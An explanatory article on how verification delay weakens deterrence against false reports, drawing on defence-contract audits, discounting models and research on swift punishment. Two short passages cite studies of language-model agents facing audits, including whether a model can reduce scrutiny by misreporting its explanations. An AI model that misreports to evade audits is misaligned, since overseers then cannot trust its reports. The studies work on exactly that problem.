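# How a delay between a report and its verification weakens the incentive to report honestly

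## Why would the timing of a check matter to someone deciding what to report?

Verification delay is the time between a report and the consequence of a later check, called verification, on whether the report was true. A report here is any statement that benefits the person, firm or AI system making it and that others cannot check immediately, such as a tax return, a forecast, a research claim or a bill for work done. Institutions that depend on such reports usually count on the threat of verification to keep them honest. That threat may weaken when the check comes months or years later. Research in economics, criminology and machine learning bears on how much it weakens and why, though the definition of delay varies.

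An engineering firm that works for the US Department of Defense under a contract priced on its actual costs submits a statement of those costs every year. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) may audit the statement to see which costs the government should bear. These audits used to run very late. *Federal Contracting* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that DCAA finished its audits in fiscal year 2016 on average 885 days after the contractor had submitted an adequate statement. The audit work took only 138 of those days. For roughly two years, the audit had not begun because DCAA had too few staff available.

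Suppose the firm has padded its costs. Four dates now matter to it:

1. Report: the firm submits the padded statement.
2. Check: some two years later, auditors compare the statement with the firm's records.
3. Notice: the firm learns whether anyone checked and what they found. This moment is the resolution of uncertainty.
4. Consequence: the firm repays the money, pays a fine or loses later contracts.

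The verification delay, T, runs from the first date to the fourth. The dates in between can move independently, and one of them can drop out. According to GAO's *Defense Contract Audit Agency* (2025), when DCAA decides not to audit a low-risk statement, it sends the government's contracting officer a memorandum saying so, so a kind of notice can occur without a check. Researchers also measure delay between different points. Zettler, Morris and colleagues, in *Assessing the celerity of arrest on 3-year recidivism patterns*, count the time from offence to arrest. Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, count from a speeding offence to the day the authority sends the ticket, which comes before delivery and the payment deadline. Two studies of "swift punishment" may therefore disagree because they measured different intervals.

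### The sum without any delay

It helps to begin with a check that follows at once. Let g be what the firm gains from a false report, p the audit probability (the chance that someone verifies the report at all) and F the penalty, meaning everything the firm loses if a check finds the report false. An honest report brings no extra gain and no penalty. A false one brings g for certain and costs F with probability p, so on average it leaves the firm with g − p × F. A firm that cares only about the average has no reason to lie when

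p × F ≥ g.

If padding the statement gains 10 and the audit probability is 0.1, the penalty F must be at least 100 to deter it. With a penalty of 50, the expected loss is 5, so padding still leaves an expected profit of 5.

F includes the gain itself wherever the auditors recover it. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which applies the same reasoning to proposals by language-model agents, splits the loss into the forfeited gain V and a further loss L. Ignoring the cost of composing the report, the condition becomes p × (V + L) ≥ V, and in the firm's case a fine of 90 on top of repaying the 10 is enough. In that paper, p is the chance of detection, which depends on both whether an audit takes place and whether it succeeds. If auditors miss half the padded statements they examine, the firm's chance of detection is 0.05 and F has to be 200.

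DCAA samples low-risk cost statements at rates between 0.5 and 10 percent. To deter padding, the penalty has to be ten times the gain at a 10 percent rate and two hundred times the gain at 0.5 percent, which is probably more than most penalties for a padded bill could reach.

The condition also assumes that p is the same whatever the firm reports, which is often untrue. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) shows that a language model explaining its answers cannot reduce scrutiny by misreporting when the audit probabilities do not depend on its report. Full independence was not needed, since setting aside 10 percent of the audit budget for checks that ignore the report made truthful reporting better than leaving everything out on almost all the test instances. DCAA's sampling rates depend partly on the dollar value of the statement, so p × F ≥ g applies only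 approximately to the engineering firm.

The condition does not include the delay, T, so a penalty of 100 in two years counts as much as a penalty of 100 tomorrow. If delay matters, it must change p, F, what the reporter believes about them, or how people learn from a penalty once it arrives.

### Foresight and learning

Criminologists make a distinction that matches this last division. In *Deterrence*, Nagin defines general deterrence as the effect of the threat of punishment, and specific deterrence as the effect of experiencing punishment on later offending. His review found, however, that prison leaves reoffending unchanged or slightly raises it, compared with sanctions outside prison.

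General deterrence depends on foresight, so a firm's accountant has to know, on the day of the report, that a check may come and roughly what it would cost. The delay the accountant expects can therefore weaken deterrence before any audit takes place. Specific deterrence depends on learning from a penalty, so the actual delay matters, because a penalty that arrives today is hard to connect with a decision made two years ago. An experienced accountant may understand the rules perfectly and still not care much about a loss two years away, while a new clerk may care a great deal about losses but not know that an entry was wrong until a letter arrives. Prompt audits would help with both problems, because the accountant would face a nearer loss and the clerk would learn of the mistake sooner.

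The most familiar effect of delay is discounting, in which people give less weight to a loss the further off it is. A delayed penalty is also less likely to be imposed or collected. GAO notes that closing a contract years after the work is done is hard because key documents and people with first-hand knowledge may no longer be available. The firm may also have closed or changed hands. These problems lower p, or the part of F that anyone can collect, so they would influence even a reporter who doesn't discount future losses. If there is a one in five chance that the evidence will be gone, an audit probability of 0.1 falls to an effective 0.08, and the necessary penalty rises from 100 to 125.

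Delay can weaken learning, since a late penalty could have many possible causes. People also learn from the wait itself. Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, point out that people learn from avoiding punishment as well as from receiving it. A firm that has heard nothing for two years has, as far as it can tell, avoided punishment. People may also read slowness as a sign of slack enforcement, which is the explanation Dušek and Traxler favour for part of what they observe among drivers. A reporter who reasons this way lowers their estimate of p, even for reports unrelated to the late case.

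Apart from any psychological effect, an earlier correction also changes behaviour sooner. A firm that reports every year and first hears from the auditors after 885 days has already submitted two more statements, possibly with the same padding. If each statement carries its own risk of a penalty, the delay need not make padding those extra statements more attractive to a calculating firm. The harm comes from firms that would have stopped if someone had told them earlier.

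However, the wait may be unpleasant enough to add to the penalty, which would give people more reason to report honestly. In Jaynes and Wilson's *Dreading delayed punishment* (2022), respondents strongly preferred to receive a sanction at once, although this preference was less firm for financial sanctions.

### Beccaria and Bentham

Two of these mechanisms are more than two centuries old. The writers who proposed them are often named together as the founders of deterrence theory, but they made different arguments about promptness.

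In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued that prompt punishment is both more just, because it spares the accused the "torment of uncertainty", and more useful. He based the second claim on the association of ideas, which he thought held human thought together. In his account, the shorter the interval between crime and punishment, the stronger and more lasting the link between them in people's minds, until they regard the crime as the cause and the punishment as its unavoidable effect. Someone tempted by the gain from a crime will then immediately think of the penalty. Delay weakens this link, so onlookers find a late punishment terrible but do not see it as a result of the crime.

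This argument is about what both the offender and the public learn, so it does not fit neatly under specific deterrence: the public can also fail to make the connection. Beccaria thought the argument applied above all to people who act on "the most immediate and familiar associations", and less to those who habitually compare many things before they decide. A contractor's finance department presumably belongs to the second group.

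The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham instead proposed making punishments larger to compensate for uncertainty and delay. In the chapter *Of the Proportion Between Punishments and Offences*, from a book first printed in 1780, his first rule is that the value of the punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence, which is the condition p × F ≥ g in words. He chose "value" over "quantity" because value includes certainty and proximity as well as size. The profit of an offence is usually more certain than the punishment and nearly always more immediate, so Bentham gave one rule that punishment must grow as it becomes less certain and another that it must grow as it becomes more distant. The first of these follows directly from the condition, since F must double if p is halved. Bentham didn't specify how much a punishment must grow for a given delay.

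Another rule is that when an offence is plainly one of a series, the punishment must also outweigh the profit from earlier offences that probably went undetected. If the engineering firm pads three statements at a gain of 10 each, and a single audit with probability 0.1 is the only check on all three, F has to be 300. A long delay before the check makes such a series more likely.

This reasoning assumes that people calculate. Bentham held that everyone does, some less exactly than others, and that the desire for money is the passion that most leads people to calculate. Reports made for money are therefore close to the best case for his argument.

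The two arguments can apply separately. If a reporter knows the audit schedule and the penalties by heart, Beccaria's worry mostly disappears, because the reporter has no connection left to learn, but Bentham's remains in full, since the penalty is still two years off. Only Beccaria's worry applies to someone who cares as much about a loss in two years as about a loss today, but has never worked out which conduct leads to it. On Bentham's account, a legislator can compensate for delay with a larger penalty, whereas on Beccaria's, enlarging a punishment that nobody connects with the crime frightens people more without teaching them which conduct leads to it.

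Bentham did use the association of ideas in the next chapter of the same book, *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. He argues there that a punishment must be learnt and remembered to work, but he concludes that it should resemble the offence and does not discuss promptness.

### How good is the evidence?

Later writers kept three properties of punishment from these two authors: certainty, severity and swiftness, which criminologists call celerity. The research on them is very uneven.

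Certainty has by far the best support. Nagin calls the evidence for it "far more convincing and consistent" than the evidence for severity, and limits the claim to the certainty of being caught. In one randomised experiment Nagin describes, police roughly doubled their patrols in high-crime places, and total crime calls there fell by 6 to 13 percent. By contrast, a careful study of offenders in Florida found almost no drop in offending at age 18, when much heavier adult penalties begin. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, also names the perceived certainty of punishment as the most important factor. The US National Institute of Justice reaches the same conclusion in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), but it draws on an earlier essay by Nagin and so adds little independent evidence.

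This finding may not apply as well to false reports. Much of the evidence on certainty concerns visible police. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in 1944, robbery and other street crimes rose sharply while fraud changed less, and a padded cost statement is more like fraud. The evidence on severity comes largely from heavier prison terms, which may not tell us much about fines on firms. Still, the finding casts doubt on Bentham's remedy. In the formula, doubling F has exactly the same effect as doubling p. If people respond less to F in practice, a bigger penalty is a poor way to make up for delay.

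Swiftness is the least studied of the three properties. Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, in *Classical deterrence theory revisited*, observe that empirical studies only occasionally include it. Nagin says it is neglected because it is hard to measure and because, except for fines, it is unclear even in theory whether swifter punishment should deter more or less, since a person may rationally want to get an unpleasant punishment over with. Dušek and Traxler surveyed scholars who had published on crime in leading economics and criminology journals. Of these, 48 percent thought swiftness played a major role in deterrence, although 35 percent knew of no evidence on its effects and another 22 percent called the evidence scarce. Mears and Stafford add that most research examines one property at a time, usually certainty, although every actual punishment has some degree of all three and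 they may well interact.

DCAA's later history shows why that interaction matters in practice. The agency had largely cleared its backlog by the end of fiscal year 2018, and the National Defense Authorization Act for that year requires it to issue findings within a year of receiving an adequate statement. Its cost audits took 188 days on average in fiscal year 2023. But officials told GAO that the backlog disappeared in large part because they had begun to sample by risk, and so audited fewer statements. A low-risk contractor is now less likely to be audited, but any audit comes sooner. Whether padding a bill has become more or less tempting depends on how much two years of delay had weakened the threat of an audit.

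## How much does a penalty lose when it lies months or years ahead?

DCAA now audits fewer cost statements but audits them sooner. Judging that trade requires knowing how much a shorter delay can make up for a lower audit probability. The condition p × F ≥ g cannot be used to work this out, because it leaves out the delay. *Crime and punishment in times of pandemics*, an article on the economics of deterrence, compares two people who owe the same $1,000 fine, one immediately and the other a year later. The later fine hurts less, so one cannot simply subtract the expected penalty from the gain.

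Two corrections put the penalty on the same footing as the gain. One is for time. Let δ be the reporter's annual discount factor, the weight that a loss one year away has relative to the same loss today. If the weight shrinks by the same proportion every year, a loss T years away counts for δ^T. The other correction is for the chance that there is nothing left to punish or to prove. Let S(T) be the chance that the evidence still exists and the authority can still reach the reporter. On the day of the report, the expected loss from lying is then worth δ^T × S(T) × p × F, and a reporter who cares only about averages has no reason to lie when

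δ^T × S(T) × p × F ≥ g.

Here p is the chance that someone tries to verify the report, whether or not the evidence still exists, so the loss of evidence is counted only in S(T). Strictly, S(T) covers two periods, because the evidence has to last until the check and the reporter has to remain within reach until the penalty.

Economists usually quote an annual discount rate, ρ, instead of the factor δ = 1/(1 + ρ). At a rate of 30 percent, a loss of 130 next year weighs as much as a loss of 100 now. If nothing disappears, so that S(T) = 1, the necessary penalty is g/p × (1 + ρ)^T. The table gives this penalty for the engineering firm, with g = 10 and p = 0.1 as before, so the penalty without delay is 100.

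| Delay | Rate of 5% a year | Rate of 30% a year | Rate of 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 100 | 102 | 106 |
| Six months | 102 | 114 | 141 |
| Two years | 110 | 169 | 400 |
| Five years | 128 | 371 | 3,200 |

A month's delay makes little difference at any of these rates. At 5 percent a year, roughly the rate a solvent firm might apply to an ordinary debt, a five-year delay raises the required penalty by only 28 percent. At 100 percent a year, five years multiplies it by 32.

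The condition also gives the cut in audit probability that faster audits can offset. DCAA's average fell from 885 days to 188, and if both figures measure the wait from submission, a penalty now arrives about 1.9 years earlier. That offsets a cut of about 9 percent in the audit probability for a firm that discounts at 5 percent a year, and about 39 percent for one that discounts at 30 percent. Any deeper cut would have made padding more attractive despite the faster audits.

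### When the evidence or the reporter disappears

Suppose that each year there is a 5 percent chance that the evidence goes missing and a separate 5 percent chance that the firm closes. The yearly chance of disappearance, h, is then about 10 percent, and S(T) = (1 − h)^T. This risk raises the penalty needed after a two-year delay from 110 to 136 at a discount rate of 5 percent, and from 169 to 209 at 30 percent. After a five-year delay at 30 percent, it raises the penalty needed from 371 to 629.

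S(T) and δ^T have the same form, so comparing them over one year is enough. Disappearance weakens the threat more than impatience does when 1 − h is less than δ, that is, when h exceeds ρ/(1 + ρ). The threshold is 4.8 percent a year for a reporter who discounts at 5 percent, 23 percent at a discount rate of 30 percent, and 50 percent at a rate of 100 percent. For a patient firm, then, a fairly ordinary risk of lost records weakens the threat more than the wait itself does. An agency that copied such a firm's records on the day of submission would lower the two-year penalty from 136 to about 122 without auditing any sooner.

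A constant h is a simplification. If a rule lets firms destroy their records after six years, S(T) may drop to almost zero on that date, after which no penalty is large enough. S(T) may also fall as F rises, because a firm that expects a ruinous fine has a reason to get rid of its files or wind itself up.

### Why a larger penalty cannot always make up the loss

The larger penalties in the table work only if an authority can collect them. A firm with assets of 150 can lose at most 150, so a fine of 371 deters it no more than a fine of 150 would. Statutes also set maximum fines. Once F reaches its limit, the audit probability p has to rise instead. If the firm can lose no more than 100 and discounts at 30 percent, p has to rise from 0.1 to 0.169 for a two-year delay and to 0.371 for a five-year delay.

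Raising p also has a limit, because p cannot exceed one. With a maximum penalty of 100 and a gain of 10, even a check that is certain to happen fails to deter once δ^T × S(T) falls below 0.1. At a discount rate of 30 percent, that happens after 8.8 years, or 6.3 years with a 10 percent yearly chance of disappearance. At a rate of 100 percent with no disappearance, it happens after 3.3 years. After that, the authority has to bring the consequence forward or postpone the gain, for example by holding the reward in escrow until someone has verified the report. More audits also take more staff. If an agency raises p with the same number of auditors, its queue gets longer and T rises.

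Interest on a late penalty cancels the effect of the delay completely only when its rate matches the reporter's discount rate. If the authority adds 5 percent a year and the reporter discounts at 30 percent, a two-year delay still requires a basic penalty of 153.

Penalties that consist of time, such as prison sentences and bans on bidding for contracts, have a different limit, because lengthening them adds years at the end, where they count least. If each year is a loss of d to the person, a sentence of s years that starts immediately has a total weight of d × (1 − δ^s)/(1 − δ), which never exceeds d/(1 − δ). Mastrobuoni and Rivers (2016), in *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence*, estimated δ at 0.74 among former prisoners in Italy. At that value, even the longest sentence weighs less than four times as much as its first year. By their calculation, doubling a five-year sentence adds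 22 percent to its weight, and doubling a ten-year sentence adds only 5 percent. They suggest that low discount factors may explain why researchers find that the severity of punishment has so little effect compared with its certainty.

### Three shapes of discounting

Everything so far uses exponential discounting, in which the weight on an outcome T years away is

D(T) = 1/(1 + ρ)^T = δ^T.

The rate is the same between any two neighbouring years. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced this model in 1937 and called its central assumption completely arbitrary. In their review of the field, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, attribute its success to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest, since no research had shown that people behave this way. (Reinforcement learning algorithms mostly use the same form, with a training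 discount γ that the designer chooses.)

In hyperbolic discounting, the rate falls as the horizon lengthens. A common version is

D(T) = 1/(1 + αT),

where α sets the degree of impatience. With α = 0.3 the curve agrees with 30 percent exponential discounting at one year. By five years the weight is 0.40 instead of 0.27, so the engineering firm's penalty has to be 250 and not 371. If people discount hyperbolically, calculations that extend a one-year rate to distant checks are too gloomy.

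Quasi-hyperbolic discounting keeps the exponential curve but marks down everything that isn't immediate by an extra factor, the present bias β:

D(0) = 1, and D(T) = β × δ^T for any later date.

With β = 0.75 and an annual rate of 5 percent, the penalty must be 100 if it is immediate, 134 if it comes after one month and 147 if it comes after two years. Most of the loss comes from having any delay at all, so an agency that cuts its delay from two years to one month gains little with a present-biased reporter. It would get most of the benefit only by making the consequence immediate. For the same reason, *Present Bias and Criminal Law* argues that present bias makes it more important for arrests to come soon after the crime.

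Present bias can also make a person's plans inconsistent. Frederick and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow. Take a reporter with β = 0.75, an annual rate of 5 percent and a penalty of 120 due two years after the report. When this person thinks about next year's statement, both the gain and the penalty lie in the future, so β applies to both and cancels out. Leaving out the discount for the coming year, which also applies to both, the expected penalty is worth 10.9 and the gain 10, so the person plans to be honest. When the statement is due, the gain is immediate and β reduces only the penalty. The expected penalty is then worth 8.2, less than the gain of 10, which favours padding. β matters less when the gain also comes late, as it does for a contractor who is paid weeks after submitting the bill and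 is therefore comparing two future dates.

Which discount curve fits people best depends on the range of delays. In a 1981 experiment that Frederick and colleagues describe, the economist Richard Thaler asked people what later sum would be as good as $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply annual rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent and look strongly hyperbolic. But when Frederick and colleagues compared results across studies and left out those with average horizons of a year or less, the decline in rates disappeared. They also describe work by Daniel Read, who measured discounting over two years and over the three eight-month periods within them. The rates for the three periods were about equal, but together they implied more discounting than the single two-year question did. Some of the apparent fall in rates may therefore come from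 how people respond to the length of an interval.

*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) pooled 86 studies to estimate present bias. After a correction for selective reporting, β was 0.938 for money (95 percent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for non-monetary rewards (0.643 to 0.857). If the same values hold for losses, present bias would raise the necessary fine by about 7 percent and the necessary non-monetary penalty by a third. The exponential condition is therefore probably good enough for fines due after several months or more.

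### What rate do people use?

The discount rate matters much more than the shape of the discount curve, and researchers agree on it less. Frederick and colleagues collected every estimate they could find, and the annual rates ranged from minus 6 percent to infinity. The range should have narrowed over the decades if the measurements were improving, but it did not. The researchers blame differences in method and the assumption that one number can represent every consideration in choices between earlier and later outcomes.

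Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual Discount Rates*, combined 927 estimates from 56 experimental studies. The mean annual rate was 80 percent and the median 37 percent. They argue that researchers tend to discard zero or negative rates as implausible while keeping very high ones, which raises the average. Their preferred corrected mean is 33 percent, which lowers the necessary penalty for the engineering firm's two-year delay from 324 to 177. The 33 percent figure is far from settled. It depends on the assumption that, without this selection, imprecise studies would not report higher rates than precise ones, and only 539 of the 927 estimates came with standard errors. Other methods in the same paper gave figures from 15 to 63 percent.

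These are mostly rates for rewards, whereas a late check threatens a loss. Frederick and colleagues report that in many studies people discount losses less than gains. Thaler asked subjects to imagine a traffic ticket and say how much they would pay if they could settle it three months, one year or three years later. Their answers implied much lower discount rates than for comparable gains. In several other studies, a substantial share of people preferred to take a loss immediately, perhaps because they dread the wait. Matousek and colleagues also find that people appear more patient when a question concerns something negative, although only about 9 percent of their estimates come from such questions. Delay therefore probably weakens a penalty less than the average rate implies.

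People also discount large gains less steeply than small ones. Thaler's subjects were indifferent on average between $15 now and $60 in a year, and between $3,000 now and $4,000 in a year, which are continuously compounded annual discount rates of 139 and 29 percent. When audits are unlikely, a penalty must be much larger than the gain from misreporting to deter it. If the pattern extends to losses, people will discount that large penalty less steeply than a small one.

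Experimenters tell their subjects to assume that a delayed payment is certain, but Frederick and colleagues doubt that people can do so. A measured rate of 33 percent may therefore include some doubt that the money will arrive. Using that rate in the condition and also multiplying by S(T) would then count some of that doubt twice. In a study they cite, 82 percent of people preferred 100 florins immediately to 110 florins in a month. When both payments had only a 50 percent chance of arriving, 39 percent chose the immediate one. Since a penalty for a false report is nearly always uncertain, its immediacy may matter less than experiments with certain payments suggest.

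A company that can borrow and lend at a market rate has no financial reason to discount a future fine at any other rate, so the 5 percent column is a sensible guide for a large contractor. But the person who pads the statement may be less patient than the company and may expect to leave before the audit.

### Are offenders less patient?

Mastrobuoni and Rivers's estimate relies on a natural experiment that began in July 2006, when the Italian parliament passed a collective pardon to relieve crowded prisons. More than 20,000 prisoners with less than three years left to serve went free within weeks. Anyone who later received a new sentence of at least two years would have to serve the pardoned remainder on top of it. Two people with the same original sentence could have very different remainders because they had entered prison on different dates.

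Mastrobuoni and Rivers followed the released prisoners for 17 months, during which about 22 percent returned to prison. The remainder comes after the new sentence, so people who discount the future should care less about it when the new sentence is long. The data fit this pattern when the length of the original sentence is used as a proxy for that of the new one. Among people whose original sentence was under a year, each extra month of remainder cut reoffending by 1.46 percentage points. The drop was 0.50 points for sentences of one to two years and close to zero for those above six years. The full model gave an annual discount factor of 0.74, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.83. At 0.74, the penalty for the padded statement would have to be 183 if it came after two years, and the confidence interval gives a range of 145 to 237.

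A factor of 0.74 corresponds to a discount rate of 35 percent, which puts the Italian prisoners very close to the corrected experimental average of Matousek and colleagues. Mastrobuoni and Rivers nevertheless consider their factor low compared with estimates for the general population, especially those based on observed behaviour. The comparison with the experimental average is rough, because that average mostly concerns small sums of money rather than years in prison.

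The estimate only partly answers the present question, because Mastrobuoni and Rivers compared earlier and later years of a sentence and did not vary the wait between offence and punishment. They also had to assume that every year in prison is equally unpleasant. If prisoners get used to prison, later years would deter less even without any discounting. Exponential discounting fitted the data better than hyperbolic discounting, but the design cannot separate β from the general unpleasantness of prison, so it does not measure how much weight a penalty loses in the step from "now" to "later".

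The estimated factor also varied widely between groups. It was 0.92 for people convicted of organising prostitution, compared with 0.72 for everyone else, and 0.99 for those with the most schooling, who made up less than 2 percent of the sample. People who run an illegal business seem to weigh the future much as a legal business would, and padding a cost statement is probably more like their offences than like street robbery.

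David Lee and Justin McCrary's Florida study of offenders reaching the age of adult penalties is at the other extreme. Mastrobuoni and Rivers report that its point estimates imply an annual discount factor of at most 0.022, although larger values remain statistically possible. At 0.022, a penalty one year away would have to be about 45 times as large as an immediate one to deter equally. Mastrobuoni and Rivers suggest that their own subjects, aged 38 on average, were less impulsive than the Florida offenders and better informed, because they had just been told the rule on their release. If so, the Florida figure partly reflects ignorance of the penalty rather than the weight that young offenders gave it.

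In *Time Discounting and Criminal Behavior* (2016), Åkerlund and co-authors compared how impatient Swedish children were at age 13, as measured by their time preferences, with official crime records covering more than 18 years. Higher discount rates predicted later crime, though the association was only about one third as strong as that between intelligence and crime. It was stronger for property crime, and stronger for whether a person offended at all than for how much crime they committed. Lower education accounted for part of the link, so impatient children may have ended up in circumstances where crime paid better, which has little to do with how they viewed punishment.

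Smaller studies disagree. Hanoch, Rolison and Gummerum (2013), in *Good things come to those who wait*, gave 89 former prisoners and 106 non-offenders 27 choices between sums of money, and found that the former prisoners discounted later payments more. Earlier work on juveniles had found no such difference. *Value preference in forensic population*, a systematic review, found two studies that followed people over time. In one, discounting did not predict new crimes over about 14 months among 213 men on parole with substance use disorders. The other, which tracked the convictions of 411 men to the age of 56, suggested that it did.

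None of this work varies the delay itself, but Loughran, Paternoster and Weiss (2012) did so with a hypothetical scenario in *Hyperbolic Time Discounting, Offender Time Preferences and Deterrence*. They asked 478 university students how likely they would be to drive drunk, and placed the gains and losses at five points between "tonight" and "10 years from now". Delaying the benefit by a week changed the students' stated intentions by nearly 10 percent, while delaying it by a month changed them by only 4 percent. Loughran and colleagues read this as hyperbolic discounting, but oddly they describe both changes as increases, though a postponed benefit should tempt people less. Delaying the costs, which is what matters for a late check, had a smaller effect. The discounting also appeared to operate independently of the risk of being caught, which gives some support to treating δ^T and p as separate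 factors. However, the students were only predicting their own behaviour and faced no real penalty.

### Devaluing the future and failing to consider it

The condition assumes that the reporter thinks about the penalty at all. *Time and Punishment* (Nagin and Pogarsky, 2004) separates two reasons why a delayed punishment may fail to deter. One is discounting, where a person considers the future consequence but gives it little weight. The other is poor impulse control, where the person acts without considering it.

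Nagin and Pogarsky tested the distinction between discounting and poor impulse control on survey data from 6,504 American adolescents. Discounting better predicted property offending and other problems that involve some deliberation. Poor impulse control better predicted behaviour driven by urges, and was the only one of the two to predict violence. Both patterns were stronger among males. The data are self-reports from young people, and the researchers call for tests on more serious offenders.

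Changes to a late check affect the two failings differently. Suppose two employees file expense claims that their employer audits a year later. One always remembers the audit but gives the penalty half its weight, so the employer can restore the full threat by doubling F or p, or part of it by auditing sooner. The other remembers the audit for only half of the claims, but gives the penalty its full weight for those. Neither doubling F nor moving the audit from twelve months to six affects the claims this employee files without thinking of the audit. A reminder on the form might help, as might a check before the employer pays.

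Most false reports that matter to institutions take some planning, which makes them more like property offences and makes discounting the more likely problem. In practice, discounting may be hard to distinguish from a failure to think about the future. *Episodic Future Thinking about the Ideal Self Induces Lower Discounting* describes an experiment in which people who imagined their ideal future selves discounted less and became less inclined to cheat. If a few minutes of thinking about the future can lower a person's measured discount rate, part of that rate may have come from not thinking about it.

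## Do courts and probation services deter more crime when they punish faster?

If delay weakened deterrence only through discounting, slightly faster courts would deter only slightly more crime. At the corrected average discount rate of 33 percent a year, finishing a case a month sooner makes offenders give the penalty about 2 percent more weight. An effect that small would be hard to find in crime statistics. A large effect would suggest that offenders are far less patient than the people in discounting experiments, or that something besides speed has changed.

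The effect of faster punishment is hard to isolate because something else usually changes too. A reform that speeds up cases often also makes punishment more certain, for example because prosecutors can charge more suspects. Slow cases also differ from fast ones in ways that may affect reoffending. *Court Delays and Criminal Recidivism* (Andersen, 2023) points out that a case may take longer because it is complex or the accused will not cooperate, and people in such cases may be more likely to offend again regardless of the delay.

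Would-be offenders may not notice a change in speed either, because few thieves can know that their local courts now take 104 days instead of 114.

### Slow courts and crime rates

Abramovaite and colleagues studied 41 police areas in England and Wales from 1994 to 2008. They related crime in each area to the share of crimes that police solved, the average prison sentence and the average wait from the offence to the end of the court case. They used the previous year's values because they expected offenders' perceptions to adapt gradually. For theft, the wait averaged 104 days. A 10 percent longer wait was associated with about 0.7 percent more theft, or 0.5 percent in a second model that accounted for the effect of crime on detection. A 10 percent higher detection rate was associated with 2.2 percent less theft, or 2.9 percent in the second model. Waits had no statistically significant effect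 on burglary or violence.

The effect on theft is small, but larger than expected from discounting. In the discounted condition, giving the penalty more weight has the same effect as raising p. At a discount rate of 33 percent, shortening the wait by ten days raises the weight by 0.8 percent, which should reduce theft by about 0.2 percent. The estimated reductions are two to four times as large. Longer sentences had no detectable effect on theft, which is also odd, since delay is supposed to work by making the sentence count for less.

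Slow courts may partly be a result of crime. Abramovaite and colleagues corrected for the effect of crime on detection but assumed that crime does not affect waits. If a lasting rise in theft lengthened waits, the longer waits could wrongly appear to have caused the rise. Burglars may also respond to delay, since the estimated effect of waits on burglary was about as large as on theft, though less precise.

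Earlier studies that Abramovaite and colleagues review are no more conclusive. Bailey (1980) found no sign that delayed executions weaken the effect of the death penalty on homicide in the United States, and Yu (1994) found no effect of the speed of punishment in drink-driving cases in New York state.

Slow courts also seem to go with more property crime in Italy, according to Pellegrina (2008), cited by Dušek and Traxler. Pellegrina used distance from the main courts to predict which courts would be slow, since distance presumably has little direct effect on theft. However, *The adverse effect of trial duration on the use of plea bargaining* explains that Italian courts must acquit a defendant whose trial exceeds a time limit, whatever the evidence. A slow court therefore lowers the chance of punishment as well as postponing it.

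Defendants appear to understand this. In the same paper's data, which cover 140 judicial districts from 2005 to 2021, defendants made less use of plea bargains where trials took longer. A plea bargain guarantees a conviction that a defendant might avoid by waiting for a slow trial. These defendants already faced charges and probably had a lawyer, so they knew more about delays than most people who are deciding whether to steal.

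A similar complication arises with a Czech reform that let police and prosecutors handle petty offences through a shorter procedure, which some districts used much more than others. Dušek's *The Effects of a Simpler Criminal Procedure on Criminal Case Outcomes* estimates that the fast track cut the police and prosecutor phase by 27 days on average and raised the probability of a charge by 6 percentage points. Whatever the starting level, 6 points is an increase of at least 6 percent in the chance of a charge. At a discount rate of 33 percent a year, that would add about three times as much deterrence as a 27-day cut in delay. Any fall in crime after the reform could therefore be due more to certainty than to speed.

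*Time to punishment* (Dušek, 2015) found only weak evidence that the reform deterred burglary and embezzlement. Recorded driving offences rose substantially, most likely because they had become easier to prosecute and police spent more time looking for them. Embezzlement is the crime in these studies most like making a false report for money, and the result only slightly supports the idea that faster punishment deters it.

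### Reoffending after fast and slow cases

Other researchers study specific deterrence by following people who have already been through the system. Zettler and colleagues matched defendants in Dallas, Texas, who were similar except for the time between their offence and their arrest. Those arrested sooner were less likely to be arrested again, although Abramovaite and colleagues report that the benefit of speed faded after 30 days. Matching can only account for differences that appear in the records. Skill at avoiding the police, for example, may affect both how long people go before their first arrest and whether police catch them again.

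An earlier Danish study, Andersen's *Using a natural experiment to measure the impact of swifter punishment* (2020), found that reoffending rose substantially among men who went to prison sooner. A 1994 policy change had shortened the wait for those who were under 20 when charged and faced prison for the first time.

The result combines the effects of ageing, incapacitation and specific deterrence, as Dušek and Traxler note, so it doesn't show that speed weakens deterrence. A man who starts his sentence earlier is younger when he leaves prison, and younger men commit more crime. He is also locked up, and unable to offend, during a different part of his youth. Specific deterrence, or what he learns from the quick penalty, is mixed in with these two effects and could even reduce his offending.

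Salt Lake City had a similar experience with a fast-track court that it opened in 2011 for people who pleaded guilty to minor crimes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Doing Time* reports that University of Utah researchers compared 726 fast-track cases with 361 similar ones from the ordinary court. The fast-track cases took 27 days instead of 147. But the fast-track defendants reached a 50 percent probability of reoffending within 250 days, compared with 600 days for the others, and the programme closed as a result.

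Good behaviour while a case is open can't account for all of this gap, because the ordinary cases stayed open only 120 days longer. The researchers suggest that going through the courts is itself a punishment, and that a very quick case removes part of it. But the fast-track court also had its own judges, lawyers and case managers, so its defendants' experience may have differed in more than speed.

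Andersen's 2023 study covers a much wider group of offenders, most of whom received fines. In January 2007 Denmark merged its 82 courts into 24 and its 54 police districts into 12. This caused long queues, and the average time from charge to outcome rose from about six months before the reform to ten months in early 2008. Andersen examined about 160,000 charges from 2005 to 2008 and tracked new convictions over the next five years. He predicted each delay from the date of the charge so that the features of individual cases would not distort the comparison.

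People with slower cases committed fewer new offences during the first two years, when most of the cases were still open. After five years they were as likely as others to have a new conviction, but they had more convictions on average, by about 0.02 for each extra month of waiting. That is about one more conviction over five years for every ten people who each wait five months longer.

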